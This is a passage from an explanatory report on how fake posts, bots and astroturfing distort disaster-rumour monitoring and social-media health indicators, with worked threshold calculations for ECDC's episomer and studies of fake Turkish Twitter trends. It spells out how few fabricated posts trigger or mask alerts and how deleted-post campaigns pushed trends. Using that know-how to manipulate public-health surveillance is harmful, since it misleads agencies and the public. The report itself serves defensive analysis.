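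False images kept circulating for weeks. In August, a Hikawa resident discovered that someone had apparently used AI to alter a photograph from his media interview, which he took as an insult to everyone in the area (News On Japan, *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online*). By late September, Japanese prefectures had joined forces against false reports after disasters (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Präfekturen schließen sich im Kampf gegen Falschmeldungen nach Katastrophen zusammen*).

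A rumour can also spread without any disaster. In 2025, many people in Japan and abroad shared a prophecy, based on a 1999 manga, that a huge earthquake would strike on 5 July. Those who shared it out of fear were mistaken but weren't trying to deceive anyone. Japanese authorities said the prophecy had no scientific basis, and no huge earthquake struck that day, but the rumour had kept some people in Hong Kong from visiting Japan.

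The Maui wildfires of 2023 led to a different kind of harm, from rumours about the responders themselves. Some accounts claimed that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports both this claim and the theory that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Thousands of people shared that theory, and activists with large followings spread it further. FEMA also saw accounts linked to China spreading a similar story about a "weather weapon".

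When Hurricane Helene hit western North Carolina in September 2024, emergency operators in Rutherford County received more than 500 requests about missing people within hours, while fallen trees and power cuts hampered the staff. Long (2026) writes in *After the Flood Came the Lies* that conspiracy theories on social media then made it harder for agencies to provide relief, though officials say they are now better prepared. In both American cases the rumours mainly misled the public and took up officials' attention, and there is no evidence that they corrupted an indicator.

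### Did bots or people spread the false reports?

The cases only partly support blaming bots for these fake reports. Lotan found bots behind the Louisiana hoax, but they failed to spread it beyond their own network. One man's joke in 2016 spread much further. About half an hour after the first Kumamoto earthquake, he posted a photograph of a lion in a street and wrote that it had escaped from the city's zoo. Users shared the post more than 20,000 times within an hour.

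Many frightened residents rang the zoo, and one user wrote that they were too scared to evacuate. The earthquake had knocked out the zoo's website, so the zoo struggled to deny the story, and the rumour subsided only when a local newspaper debunked it two days later. Police arrested the man, but he escaped prosecution after he and his parents apologised to the zoo in person. Twitter was not paying users for views in 2016, so false reports can spread without such payments.

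Ordinary users who pass such stories on often mean well. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* cites research by its author's group in which many people who spread rumours did so because they were anxious or thought it would help others. Ryall reported in *Fake posts about Japan earthquake put spotlight on nuisance actors, scammers* that, after the Noto earthquake, well-meaning users made false pleas look more credible by repeating them. Hashtags such as "#SOS" and "#Pleaseretweet" encouraged them to do so.

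Shibuya and Nakazato measured language and did not test for automation, so their study can't show that bots posted the overseas copies from Noto, even though those copies look like the best evidence for bots. The man in Pakistan appears to have been a real person looking for extra income. Some of the other accounts may well have used software, since copying the same text many times is easy to automate, but a profile in another language doesn't show that an account is automated or that its user lives abroad.

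The two researchers also looked at the earliest post in each pattern, which was probably the original. Among these posts, the share of users who did not appear to use Japanese fell from 91.9% to 55.1%, so nearly half of the copied texts seem to have started with Japanese-speaking users. The estimate is rough because the researchers collected their data three weeks after the earthquake and could not see posts that had already disappeared. If a hoaxer had deleted a false plea by then, the earliest surviving copy would look like the original.

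Even so, the gap matters when cleaning the data. Removing accounts with foreign-language profiles would have taken most of the copies out of a count of rescue requests, but also genuine pleas from foreign residents of the peninsula. It would have kept the man from Saitama, whose posts sent police to a house in Wajima that had not collapsed.

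## How many fabricated posts does it take to move an indicator?

The man from Saitama posted about a dozen times. If a country normally had one post a day about measles, a dozen more on the same day would cause episomer to raise an alert. If it normally had a thousand, the extra dozen would be indistinguishable from the usual daily variation. The effect of fabricated posts therefore depends mostly on how many posts an indicator already counts and how much that number changes from day to day.

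Arithmetic is enough to show how much fabricated posts affect alerts and nowcasts. There is also field evidence from Turkey, where coordinated accounts created tens of thousands of fake trending topics on Twitter.

### The alert threshold

ECDC publishes episomer's alert rule in the user documentation. For each topic and country, the software calculates the mean of the previous seven daily counts and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. The count for the latest 24 hours must then exceed this threshold:

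threshold = mean + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/7)

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of days. Statisticians use this distribution when they have only a few observations. The factor depends on a setting called alpha (α), the share of ordinary days on which the software should raise an alert by chance. With the default α of 0.025, t is about 2.45. The square root, about 1.07, accounts for the uncertainty in a mean taken from only seven days.

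Suppose episomer has counted 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 and 0 posts about measles in France over the past week. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.15, so the threshold is 1 + 2.45 × 1.15 × 1.07, or just over 4, and it takes five posts to raise an alert. On a day with one genuine post, four fabricated ones would be enough.

ECDC's documentation also describes a simpler rule, the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations, which would put the threshold at 3.3. ECDC rejects this rule because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimates. Allowing for that uncertainty means it takes one more post to trigger an alert. The formula also assumes that daily counts follow a bell curve. Counts of 0 to 3 plainly don't, so the true rate of chance alerts on a quiet topic may differ from 2.5%.

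In the extreme case of a week without posts, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the threshold is zero and a single post exceeds it. A subscriber's choice to receive or refuse one-post alerts matters here.

If a topic has a mean of 1,000 posts a day and a standard deviation of 100, its threshold is about 1,262, so on an average day it would take more than 260 extra posts to raise an alert. This busy topic is proportionally more sensitive than the quiet one, because a rise of 26% is enough, whereas the quiet one needs five times its usual number. But someone fabricating posts would need only four to raise an alert on the quiet topic. The threshold also rises with the variation in daily posts. If the busy topic had a standard deviation of 300, its threshold would be about 1,785.

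Episomer probably finds few posts for most of what it monitors. Espinosa expected 5,000 posts a day, which would be 25 per country for all diseases combined if they were divided evenly among 200 countries. Bluesky's users are not spread evenly, so many countries must have fewer.

### Correcting for many countries

The software applies the rule to every country, so with 200 countries an α of 0.025 would raise about five chance alerts a day for each topic. To prevent this, episomer by default divides α by the number of countries (the Bonferroni correction). For 200 countries, α falls to 0.000125 and t rises from 2.45 to about 7.7.

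| Topic in one country | Mean posts per day | Standard deviation | Threshold without correction | Threshold corrected for 200 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1.15 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Busy | 1,000 | 100 | 1,262 | 1,824 |

The quiet topic now needs 11 posts. The exact number of countries hardly matters here, since 195 or 250 would give the same result.

The correction prevents far more false alerts from chance than from deception, because eleven posts are not much harder to fabricate than five. The higher threshold also applies to honest posts, so ten families writing about a real outbreak on the same day would no longer raise an alert. ECDC lets users set a separate α for each topic, so they can accept more false alerts for a disease that would be dangerous to miss. But any setting that raises an alert for ten real posts can also be triggered by ten fabricated ones. After a week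 without posts, the correction has no effect because t multiplies a standard deviation of zero.

High post volume does not protect busy topics much either. In their advertising test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 fake comments, less than one cent each. They did not buy these on Bluesky, but the price suggests that almost anyone could afford a few hundred posts.

A false alert is also easier to inspect on a quiet topic. An alert based on 11 posts is easy to cause, but a member of staff can read all 11 in a few minutes. On a busy topic, an alert based on 1,824 posts is harder to cause, but nobody will read them all, so the analyst has to rely on the most common words and links.

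### How a false surge can hide a real one

Fabricated posts stay in the calculation after the day they appear. Suppose someone added 17 fabricated posts on the fourth day of the example week, raising that day's count from 3 to 20. The mean would rise from 1 to 3.4 and the standard deviation from 1.15 to 7.3. The threshold, without the correction for many countries, would rise from 4.0 to 22.6. Until that day dropped out of the seven-day window, a real outbreak that produced 15 posts a day would raise no alert.

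Most of the increase in the alert threshold comes from the standard deviation, which rises when one day's count is far above the rest of the week's. The 20 posts would have caused an alert on the day they appeared, giving staff a reason to investigate. But if staff dismissed that alert as false, the posts would still be in the baseline.

If a spam campaign instead adds exactly 20 irrelevant posts to every day of the original week, the mean rises by 20 but the variation stays the same, so the threshold is 24.0. A real rise of ten posts would bring the total to 31 and still raise an alert. But if the spam ended just as the real reports began, the total would be 11, less than half the threshold, and no alert would be raised.

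ECDC's documentation acknowledges that past surges can hide important later ones, and episomer reduces their weight. It gives each of the seven days a score that measures how far the day's count lies from the others, relative to how much the others vary. A day whose score is above a cut-off then counts for less, by this formula:

weight = (cut-off ÷ score)⁴

A day with twice the cut-off score has one sixteenth of the normal weight. The software then recalculates the mean and standard deviation with the new weights.

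This works very well on a single bad day. The day with 20 posts has a score of about 22. The documentation cites research that recommends a cut-off equivalent to about 3.7 for so few observations. That cut-off reduces the bad day's weight to less than a thousandth and lowers the threshold from 22.6 to 2.9, so three posts would now raise an alert.

The repair fails when the surge lasts several days. If three of the seven days have 20 posts, none of them looks unusual beside the other two, an effect statisticians call masking. Each has a score of only about 1.2, so all three keep their full weight and the threshold is about 36. A news story that people discuss for three days would cause masking as easily as a spam campaign.

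Users can also compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. This setting is meant for topics that follow a weekly pattern, but it would also reduce masking, because a three-day surge would add only one inflated value to any baseline. However, that value would stay in the baseline for weeks instead of days.

Reducing the weight of outliers affects real and false surges alike. It leaves the fabricated posts in the daily total, and because it brings the threshold back down, a second false surge can raise another alert. When ECDC tried the method on its own Ebola data, the software found three additional signals. These are useful only if some of them correspond to real events, which cannot be determined from the calculation alone.

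### Moving a nowcast

An alert rule ignores everything below its threshold, but every post moves a nowcast a little. Take a simple one, in which past clinic data have shown that the percentage of people with flu is about four times the percentage of posts that report having it:

estimated flu = 4 × share of flu posts

If 500 of 100,000 posts report flu, the share is 0.5% and the estimate is 2.0%. Adding 250 fabricated reports raises the share to 750 in 100,250, or about 0.75%, and the estimate to about 3.0%.

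The fabricated posts equal only a quarter of one percent of the 100,000 posts collected, but they raise the estimate by half because they are added to a count of only 500 genuine flu posts. In the terms of Priedhorsky and colleagues, the deceptiveness of the flu count is now one third. A large collection of posts therefore doesn't protect the estimate if few of them concern the illness. Weighting posts by the estimated reliability of their sources would change the result, but a plain share counts every post equally.

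Lowering this estimate would take far more fabricated posts. Posts about other subjects reduce the share only by increasing the total, so halving the estimate to 1.0% would take 100,000 of them. Fabricated posts are therefore more likely to exaggerate an illness in this kind of nowcast than to conceal it.

Official clinic figures limit the damage, because a steady error lasts only until they arrive and someone acts on them. If the clinics report a week or two later that the true level was 2.0%, the epidemiologists can see that their estimate was one percentage point too high and can reduce the multiplier from 4 to about 2.67. The estimate is then correct again, as long as the 250 fabricated posts keep coming.

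The new multiplier is right only while the contamination stays the same. If the fabricated posts stop, the share returns to 0.5% and the estimate falls to 1.3%, although the true level is still 2.0%. If they continue and real flu doubles to 4.0%, the estimate is only 3.3%. If the epidemiologists instead subtracted the surplus from the share and kept the multiplier at 4, they would get the doubled level nearly right, but their estimate would drop to 1.0% once the posts stopped. Each change in the contamination causes a new error that lasts until the next clinic report.

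They can also limit the error by combining sources, as ILI Nearby did. Averaging the latest clinic figure (2.0%) with the contaminated estimate (3.0%) gives 2.5%, which halves the error. It would also halve the response to a real increase in flu that had not yet reached the clinic figures. A nowcast is therefore least protected before the official data arrive, which is when people need it.

### Fake trends in Turkey

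These calculations assume that someone posts the fabrications. In Turkey, operators have for years posted fabrications to move a different indicator, Twitter's list of trending topics. The list is supposed to show what many people have suddenly begun to discuss, and journalists and researchers use it as a rough measure of public opinion.

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, last updated in 2021) describes how operators faked these trends. Astroturfing means imitating grassroots support. Accounts under common control posted the same phrase at almost the same moment, surrounded by random Turkish words. One post translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts usually deleted the posts within ten minutes.

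Twitter updated the list every five minutes but did not check whether the posts it had counted still existed, so the phrase could reach the list after all the posts that put it there had been deleted. This happened in 1,166 of the 1,650 fake trends for which the researchers could compare the two times. Ordinary users then saw the phrase, and some began posting about it.

Twitter's method for ranking trends is secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a threshold as they can for episomer. Observed cases suggest that hundreds of posts could be enough. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) describes 200 bots that posted the Turkish for "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within one minute. The phrase reached first place in Turkey and eighth place worldwide.

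The operation involved about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 bots between 2015 and 2022, by Elmas's count. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47% of the top five trends in Turkey on an average day. Twitter removed or disabled the bots in large batches at least six times from June 2018 on, and the operators replaced them with accounts created long before. The share of fake trends fell to 10% by March 2022 but was back up to 20% in November.

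Many of these "bots" also belonged to real people. Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 active accounts and found that 486 had recent, original posts and conversations that looked human. They suspect that operators had taken over most or all of these, and 13 owners they contacted had lost partial control of their accounts. Some owners had not known, while others knew but did not think it serious enough to deal with because the posts vanished so quickly.

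The researchers detected fake trends using a 1% sample of all tweets, which included a record of deletions. They labelled a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted tweets made of random words, and if more than 45% of all the random-word tweets about it had been deleted. Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to roughly 400 in total. The researchers tested this method on 195 fake trends and 656 others that people had labelled by hand. The method misclassified none of the 656 as fake and missed about 1% of the fake trends.

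Such accuracy is rare in this field, and it depends on an unusually crude pattern. A real user has no reason to post nonsense about milk, frost and panels and delete it minutes later. The method would miss a campaign that used sensible sentences or left its posts online. It also misses attacks too small to show up in the sample, so the totals are lower limits.

Most customers had no interest in deceiving researchers. Elmas and colleagues sorted 6,566 fake trends from 2019 by subject. About a third were advertisements, mainly for betting sites, and 802 were political. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, which suggests that independent operators sold trends to anyone who paid. Another 1,219 trends were appeals to the government, such as calls for more jobs for food engineers or for the pardon of prisoners. These would especially mislead an official who used the trending list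 to find out what the public wanted. None of the categories concerned disease.

The accounts also gave false locations, so a map based on the location tags would have been badly wrong. Fake trends accounted for about a quarter of the tweets in the researchers' data but 78% of those with a location tag. In one week of tracking, 384 of the accounts had tags in at least two places, and the distances between each account's tags added up to 24,582 kilometres on average.

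### The studies that one fake trend misled

On 3 September 2018, coordinated accounts pushed the hashtag #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") into the trends in Turkey. It then attracted a lot of genuine discussion, much of it critical of the slogan, and the press covered it widely.

At least five academic studies later used or cited the hashtag as something the Turkish public had started. One attributed it to fear of a new wave of migration. The bots' posts were gone by the time researchers collected the tweets, and nearly all the remaining tweets came from people reacting to the trend. Even a perfect bot detector would therefore not have corrected the researchers' account of where the hashtag came from.

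This is unusually strong evidence that fabricated posts can corrupt a measure of opinion, but it concerns how the discussion began. Real people wrote the later posts, and a study of the attitudes to refugees expressed in them might still have described those attitudes correctly. The mistake was to treat the hashtag's sudden appearance as a sign that public feeling had changed.

A health monitor could make the same mistake. By default, episomer searches Bluesky once an hour, so it would miss many posts that disappeared within ten minutes but collect the genuine posts that followed. If bots got an imaginary outbreak trending this way, an analyst might receive an alert based entirely on posts from real, worried people, with no trace in the data of what had alarmed them. No one has documented such a case, and checking other sources would still reveal the false alarm.

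### Does the weakness persist on X?

Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks after the first report and promised to forward the second, but the researchers saw no sign of progress. As a simple remedy, they proposed taking deleted posts into account when ranking trends. Reddit, a discussion site, appears to resist this kind of manipulation because it ranks threads by their current votes.

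The latest direct evidence dates from 7 April 2023, about five months after the main dataset ends and after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Elmas found that the attacks were continuing shortly before the Turkish election, and that fake trends made up 9% to 35% of all trends, depending on the day. Some fake trends now promoted political campaigns that were likely to have more influence than the earlier advertisements.

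More recent work does not settle whether X has since fixed the flaw. *Large Engagement Networks for Classifying Coordinated Campaigns and Organic Twitter Trends* (Gopalakrishnan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses fake trends of this kind as labelled examples for telling campaigns from spontaneous topics, but does not test the current list. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had become better at removing purchased engagement. About 43% of what they bought there in late 2025 was still online after four weeks, compared with 62% in the previous round and 100% on Bluesky. They did not test trends, and removal after several weeks comes too late for a list that changes every five minutes or an alert that goes out within hours.

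Fake accounts remain on X. In the summer of 2026, the company announced that a foreign adversary was behind accounts spreading messages against data centres, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. But there appears to be no public evidence since April 2023 showing whether deleted posts still count towards trends. An outside test would need a live record of posts and deletions, because the posts that create a fake trend are usually gone before anyone sees the trend.

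## How much health discussion comes from bots, and does removing them change the results?

Estimates of how much health discussion on Twitter came from bots or advertisers range from 9% to 93%. Most of these figures don't contradict each other, because the researchers sampled different topics, used different software and often defined "bot" differently. All of them predate Twitter's renaming as X in 2023. They may not hold for X today, because it has since started paying users for views and bot operators can now generate varied text cheaply. They also don't cover Bluesky, TikTok or Weibo. They are still useful for seeing which indicators change when researchers remove bots.

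### E-cigarettes and the advertisers

The highest shares of automated or promotional posts are in discussions of e-cigarettes, which sellers advertised heavily on Twitter. *Using Twitter Data to Gain Insights into E-cigarette Marketing* classed 93% of 1.67 million posts from July 2008 to February 2013 as advertising. *Vaporous Marketing* (Clark, Jones and colleagues, 2016) classed 80% of about 850,000 posts from 2012 to 2014 as automated or promotional. But *A Content Analysis of Vaping Advertisements on Twitter, November 2014* (Sowles, Krauss and colleagues, 2016) found advertisements in only 23% of a random sample of 5,000 posts.

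Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Clark and colleagues counted any post with at least three marketing terms as automated, whoever wrote it, and also counted posts from accounts that their software classified as automated. Sowles and colleagues counted only advertisements. They also searched for words related to vaping, which enthusiasts use among themselves.

The volume of advertising also rose and fell sharply between 2008 and 2013, while other posts increased slowly and steadily. Advertising surged around October 2011, driven by accounts that stopped posting about e-cigarettes a few months later. Many of these accounts had names made of random letters and numbers, and the researchers suspected a coordinated campaign. Anyone who used the total number of posts to measure public interest in e-cigarettes would have been measuring marketing.

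Allem, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *E-Cigarette Surveillance With Social Media Data*, examined what the bots were posting about. They collected 6.2 million posts between December 2016 and April 2017, then used keywords to remove the 65% that were spam unrelated to e-cigarettes, leaving about 2.2 million. To separate bots from people, they used BotOrNot (later renamed Botometer), which scores an account from 0 to 1 according to how much it behaves like a bot. They treated accounts scoring 0.6 or more as bots.

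The researchers used odds ratios to compare the hashtags of bots and people. A ratio above 1 means that a hashtag made up a larger share of the bots' hashtags than of the people's. The ratio was 2.27 for #quitsmoking and 2.89 for #ismog, the name of a new device, but only 0.19 for #vapecommunity. An agency that counted every post would therefore have overestimated how often people discussed e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking. The ratio for #health was 1.00, so it made up the same share of both groups' hashtags.

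### The vaccine study and its 93%

According to Gizmodo, David Broniatowski's team first hoped to use tweets as a faster, cheaper substitute for surveys of attitudes to vaccination. But opponents of vaccination seemed far more common on Twitter than in the surveys, and the team began to examine who was posting.

The resulting study, published in 2018, drew on 1.79 million tweets from July 2014 to September 2017. According to a summary in The Communication Initiative's *Weaponized Health Communication*, Russian trolls, sophisticated bots and content polluters all tweeted about vaccines at higher rates than average users. These accounts could still have written only a small part of the discussion if there were few of them.

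Terry, Ramos and Hall, in *Influential Article Review*, reprint the study's finding that 93% of a random sample of accounts discussing vaccines had intermediate or unavailable Botometer scores. The study's researchers could not classify these accounts, and many may have belonged to ordinary people, so the 93% is not an estimate of the share of bots. Broniatowski himself said it was impossible to know exactly how many of the tweets came from bots and trolls, according to George Washington University.

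The unclassified accounts were more polarised and more opposed to vaccination than accounts that were probably human. The researchers suspected that trolls and well-disguised bots were overrepresented in this group. Easily identified bots posted more neutral messages, so removing only these bots might make the discussion look more divided.

A perfect bot detector would not have removed the Russian trolls either, because people ran those accounts. The researchers traced the hashtag #VaccinateUS to the Internet Research Agency. Of the posts that used the hashtag, 43% favoured vaccination, 38% opposed it and 19% were neutral.

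### Why COVID-19 estimates run from 9% to 67%

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers ran bot detectors on their data. *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) classified 22% of accounts as bots, while *The Mutual Influence of the World Health Organization (WHO) and Twitter Users* (Tahamtan, Potnis and colleagues, 2022) classified 67% as bots. Two other papers measured the share of posts. *Framing of and Attention to COVID-19 on Twitter* (Tahamtan, Potnis and colleagues, 2021) attributed 39% of posts to bots, and *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributed 9%.

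| Share attributed to bots | What the researchers counted | Sample | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Posts | #coronavirus, at three points from January to March 2020 | Botometer |
| 22% | Accounts | Accounts discussing COVID-19 | Botometer |
| 39% | Posts | 22 trending US hashtags and related ones, March 2020 | tweetbotornot |
| 67% | Accounts | WHO followers in six professional categories, January to July 2020 | tweetbotornot |

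The same team produced the 67% and 39% figures, using the same software package and a cut-off of 0.5. The accuracy figures in the two papers differ, so the team may have used different versions of the package's model, but the samples differed much more. For the 67% figure, the researchers selected WHO followers whose profiles contained words associated with certain occupations. The categories included news organisations and companies as well as doctors, academics and politicians.

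It is hard to believe that two thirds of these accounts were deceptive bots. A newspaper or clinic may post links and announcements all day, which a detector can classify as automated. Other accounts may have been fake followers with invented occupations. The published figure does not separate the two groups.

Counting posts instead of accounts can also change the answer. In the 2013 e-cigarette data, Clark and colleagues' software labeled about half of the classifiable accounts as automated, but about 80% of the posts ended up in the automated category. Part of the difference comes from the rule about marketing terms, which applied to posts from any account.

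The 9% and 39% figures are easier to compare because both are shares of posts from early 2020, leave out simple reposts and use a cut-off of 0.5. They differ mainly in the hashtags and the detector used. Shi and colleagues also excluded accounts that Botometer could not score, including suspended ones. If Twitter had suspended many of those accounts for automated behaviour, the exclusion would have lowered their estimate.

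The choice of cut-off matters most when many accounts have middling scores. Raising it from 0.5 to the 0.6 that Allem and colleagues used would reclassify every account scoring between those values from bot to human.

None of the four figures is a bot rate for Twitter as a whole, which would require a random sample of all active accounts. These researchers sampled people and organisations that were discussing a pandemic or following a health agency. Botometer's creators estimated a general rate of 9% to 15% of accounts, which *Your Tweets Matter* (2022) cites as a reason for removing bots from vaccine data. But a general rate can't be used to predict the rate in a particular discussion, as the e-cigarette posts show.

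### When removal changes apparent opinion

For an indicator that averages posts, such as a measure of mood, the effect of the bots is simple to calculate:

error = bot share × (bots' average − people's average)

Leaving bots in the data causes a large error only if they are numerous and differ substantially from people. Clark and colleagues' data meet both conditions. They measured the happiness of the words in each post on a scale from 1 to 9. For 2013, automated posts averaged 6.17 and human posts 5.84. Of the posts they classified, 82% were automated, so including them would have raised the average by about 0.27, to 6.11, if the posts were of similar length.

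The error of 0.27 was nearly four times as large as the change in opinion that the researchers wanted to detect, a fall of 0.07 in human posts between 2013 and 2014. They had also left "free" and "trial" out of the comparison because advertisers used these cheerful words so often. Including both would have raised the automated average to 6.59 and the error to about 0.61.

For COVID-19, the bots' effect on average sentiment was much smaller. *Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports an average of 0.0109 for non-bot accounts and −0.0155 for undeclared bots, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even if bots had written 67% of the posts, they would have lowered the overall average by less than 0.02. Individual posts varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in each group.

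The difference was statistically significant, but with so many posts even a trivial difference can be. Even so, a bot share above about 41% would push the overall average below zero, and an analyst might report that the public mood had turned negative when it had barely changed.

Shi and colleagues found that bots and people expressed the same overall sentiment, positive or negative, on almost every COVID-19 topic. Bots were more negative than people on the most negative topics, so removing them might change the average sentiment for one of those topics more than the average across all topics.

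A similar calculation applies to counts of supporters and opponents. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks*, which covers Spanish-language posts from December 2020 to April 2021, found that bots made up 14.31% of users in the pro-vaccination network and 16.19% in the anti-vaccination network. If the networks had been the same size, removing all the bots would have raised the pro-vaccination share of users from 50% to only 50.6%, because the two networks had similar shares of bots. Bots might have distorted a count of posts more if those on one side posted more often.

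Bots can exaggerate support for vaccines as well as opposition to them. The review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* cites research in which 77% of bots favoured vaccination. Removing those bots would make the public look more hostile to vaccines, so an analyst can't correct for bots by assuming that they all favour the same side.

Bots may distort lists of popular topics more than measures of average mood. Zhang and colleagues found that bots concentrated on public health news, while people wrote more about their own health and daily lives. In the vaccine posts examined in *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots*, bots commonly paired #trump with #votebluetosaveamerica, an appeal to vote for the Democrats. Common pairs among other accounts included #research with #science. An agency using popular hashtags to learn which questions about vaccines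 worried people could easily have mistaken the bots' election messages for public concerns about vaccines.

Most of this evidence compares bots with people. It shows that removing bots could change an indicator, but the size of the change also depends on the bot share, and detectors give different estimates of that share. A more direct test is to run the whole analysis with and without bots. *Investigating Dissemination of Scientific Information on Twitter* (2021) did this when mapping which topics of opioid research attracted attention. Anyone who already has bot scores can do the same with little extra work.

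*Your Tweets Matter* removed bots and organisations before comparing the mood of tweets with US vaccination rates. This was sensible, since neither group represents the public. But only a second analysis that includes those accounts can show whether a finding depends on removing them.

### Filtering and disease tracking

Disease indicators are easier to test because researchers can compare filtered and unfiltered counts with medical records. Edo-Osagie, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this for asthma and breathing difficulties in *Twitter mining using semi-supervised classification for relevance filtering in syndromic surveillance*. Syndromic surveillance means tracking symptoms, for example through calls to doctors, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

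The team collected 10.7 million English-language tweets with terms such as "asthma" and "wheezing". They removed reposts, duplicate texts and repeated tweets by one user on the same day, along with posts by bots, news sites and blogs. They also tried to exclude posts from outside the United Kingdom. This left 127,145 tweets, or 1.2%. Much of the reduction may have come from the location filter, so the 98.8% removed is not a measure of contamination.

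The researchers then trained a classifier to keep posts by or about someone who had symptoms at the time. They applied it to tweets from June to August 2016 and compared the daily results with calls to out-of-hours family doctors and to NHS 111, the health service's telephone line.

The unfiltered series had many peaks that did not appear in the medical data. With the best classifier, the correlation between the tweets and doctors' calls about asthma, wheezing or breathing difficulty was 0.414, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. As a check, the team compared the tweets with calls about diarrhoea, which should have been unrelated, and found a correlation of 0.04.

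Filtering therefore made the series more useful, though 0.414 is still a modest correlation. The team did not test bot removal separately, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown. The choice of relevance classifier clearly mattered, since two others reached only about 0.25 on the same calls.

The classifier also did worse on newer tweets. On those posted about two years after its training data, it found only 59% of the relevant posts, and most of the posts it accepted were irrelevant. An agency would have to keep retraining such a filter, or it would gradually lose its benefits as everyday language changed.

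Flu studies show the effects of filtering more clearly, although their filters did not specifically target bots. Aslam, Tsou and colleagues (2014), in *The Reliability of Tweets as a Supplementary Method of Seasonal Influenza Surveillance*, collected tweets containing "flu" from within 17 miles of the centres of 11 US cities. They compared weekly tweet counts with the share of clinic patients who had flu-like illness. A classifier that kept only tweets from people who were probably ill improved the correlation in five of the ten cities with suitable clinic data.

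Simpler filters had mixed results. When the researchers dropped reposts, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.50 in Chicago and from 0.63 to 0.74 in Cleveland, but it fell from 0.76 to 0.64 in Denver. Reposts may sometimes reflect real local illness, or the Denver result may be due to chance, since one flu season provides only about 22 weekly figures.

Removing posts with links comes closer to removing bots. Among Clark and colleagues' automated e-cigarette posts, 92% contained a link, while people posting about their own flu have little reason to include one. For an earlier flu season, *The Complex Relationship of Realspace Events and Messages in Cyberspace* gives correlations between posts and clinic data in 11 cities, with and without the posts that contained links. Removing those posts raised the correlation in eight cities, made no difference in two and lowered it in New York, from 0.23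 to 0.17. The largest gains were in Portland, from 0.33 to 0.52, and Nashville, from 0.53 to 0.66.

These gains cannot all be due to bots, because people also share links to news about flu. Correlation also can't reveal some kinds of contamination. If bots added 500 posts every week, the total would still rise and fall with the illness, and the correlation would be the same with or without them. An unchanged correlation therefore suggests that bots haven't distorted the timing of a flu season, but they may still have inflated estimates of its size.

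### What first-person filters already exclude

A filter that keeps only first-person reports removes many bot posts without having to identify the bots. Most of the automated posts described above advertise products, repeat news or argue about politics, and few describe symptoms. In the asthma study, 92% of the labelled training tweets that contained "pollution" were irrelevant, whereas 84% of those with "wheezing" were relevant.

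*Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (Davoudi, Klein and colleagues, 2019) drew its accounts from users who had announced their own pregnancy on Twitter. Two annotators checked 10,417 accounts by hand and classed 413 of the 8,262 still available to view, or 5%, as bots. They counted any account that did not appear to post personal information as a bot, so the total included shops, forums and support groups run by people. However, a fifth of the accounts had become private or disappeared, and some of those may have been bots that Twitter had suspended.

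Running a bot detector on accounts that have already passed a first-person filter can remove more genuine users than bots. At its default setting, Botometer would have flagged about 10% of these accounts as bots, twice the share found by the manual check. Nearly three quarters of the flagged accounts would have been genuine users, and almost half of the bots would have been missed.

This makes counts of personal symptoms less vulnerable to ordinary bots than measures of opinion, where an advertisement or a political slogan can be mistaken for someone's view. But accounts that pretend to be patients can still distort symptom counts.

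Episomer's alerts lack even this protection, because its keyword searches don't require first-person reports. No one seems to have published a comparison of such alerts, or of maps of rescue requests, before and after removing bots. After the Noto earthquake, NICT checked for false rescue requests, not for bots. ECDC could test its alerts by comparing counts with and without bot filtering before it deletes the posts.

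## How reliably can fake accounts be identified?

An agency can compare an indicator with and without bots only if it can find the bots. It also has to decide whether it is looking for automated accounts or fake ones. A bot detector tests for automation, so it may flag a legitimate feed of earthquake readings and miss twenty fake accounts that one person runs by hand.

Some detection methods score each account separately. Others examine who is connected to whom, or search for groups of accounts that behave alike.

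### How Botometer scored an account

Botometer, the tool behind many estimates of the share of bots in health research, scored accounts one at a time. Its developers at Indiana University began with accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". For each account, the software calculated more than 1,000 features describing its profile, friends, reposts and mentions, the timing of its posts, and their language and sentiment (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*). A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned which features were typical of the labelled bots. Botometer scored new accounts on the same features, and researchers applied their chosen cut-off to the scores.

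This approach assumes that the labels are right and that new bots resemble old ones. Yang, Varol and colleagues acknowledged problems with both assumptions. Researchers have no agreed working definition of a social bot, and even experienced researchers struggle to classify some accounts. Bot operators also keep changing their methods to avoid detection.

Botometer did very well on its developers' own tests. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of COVID-19 posts, cites an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, which means a randomly chosen bot had a 99% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen human. The AUC doesn't depend on how common bots are, so it can't show what share of flagged accounts are really bots.

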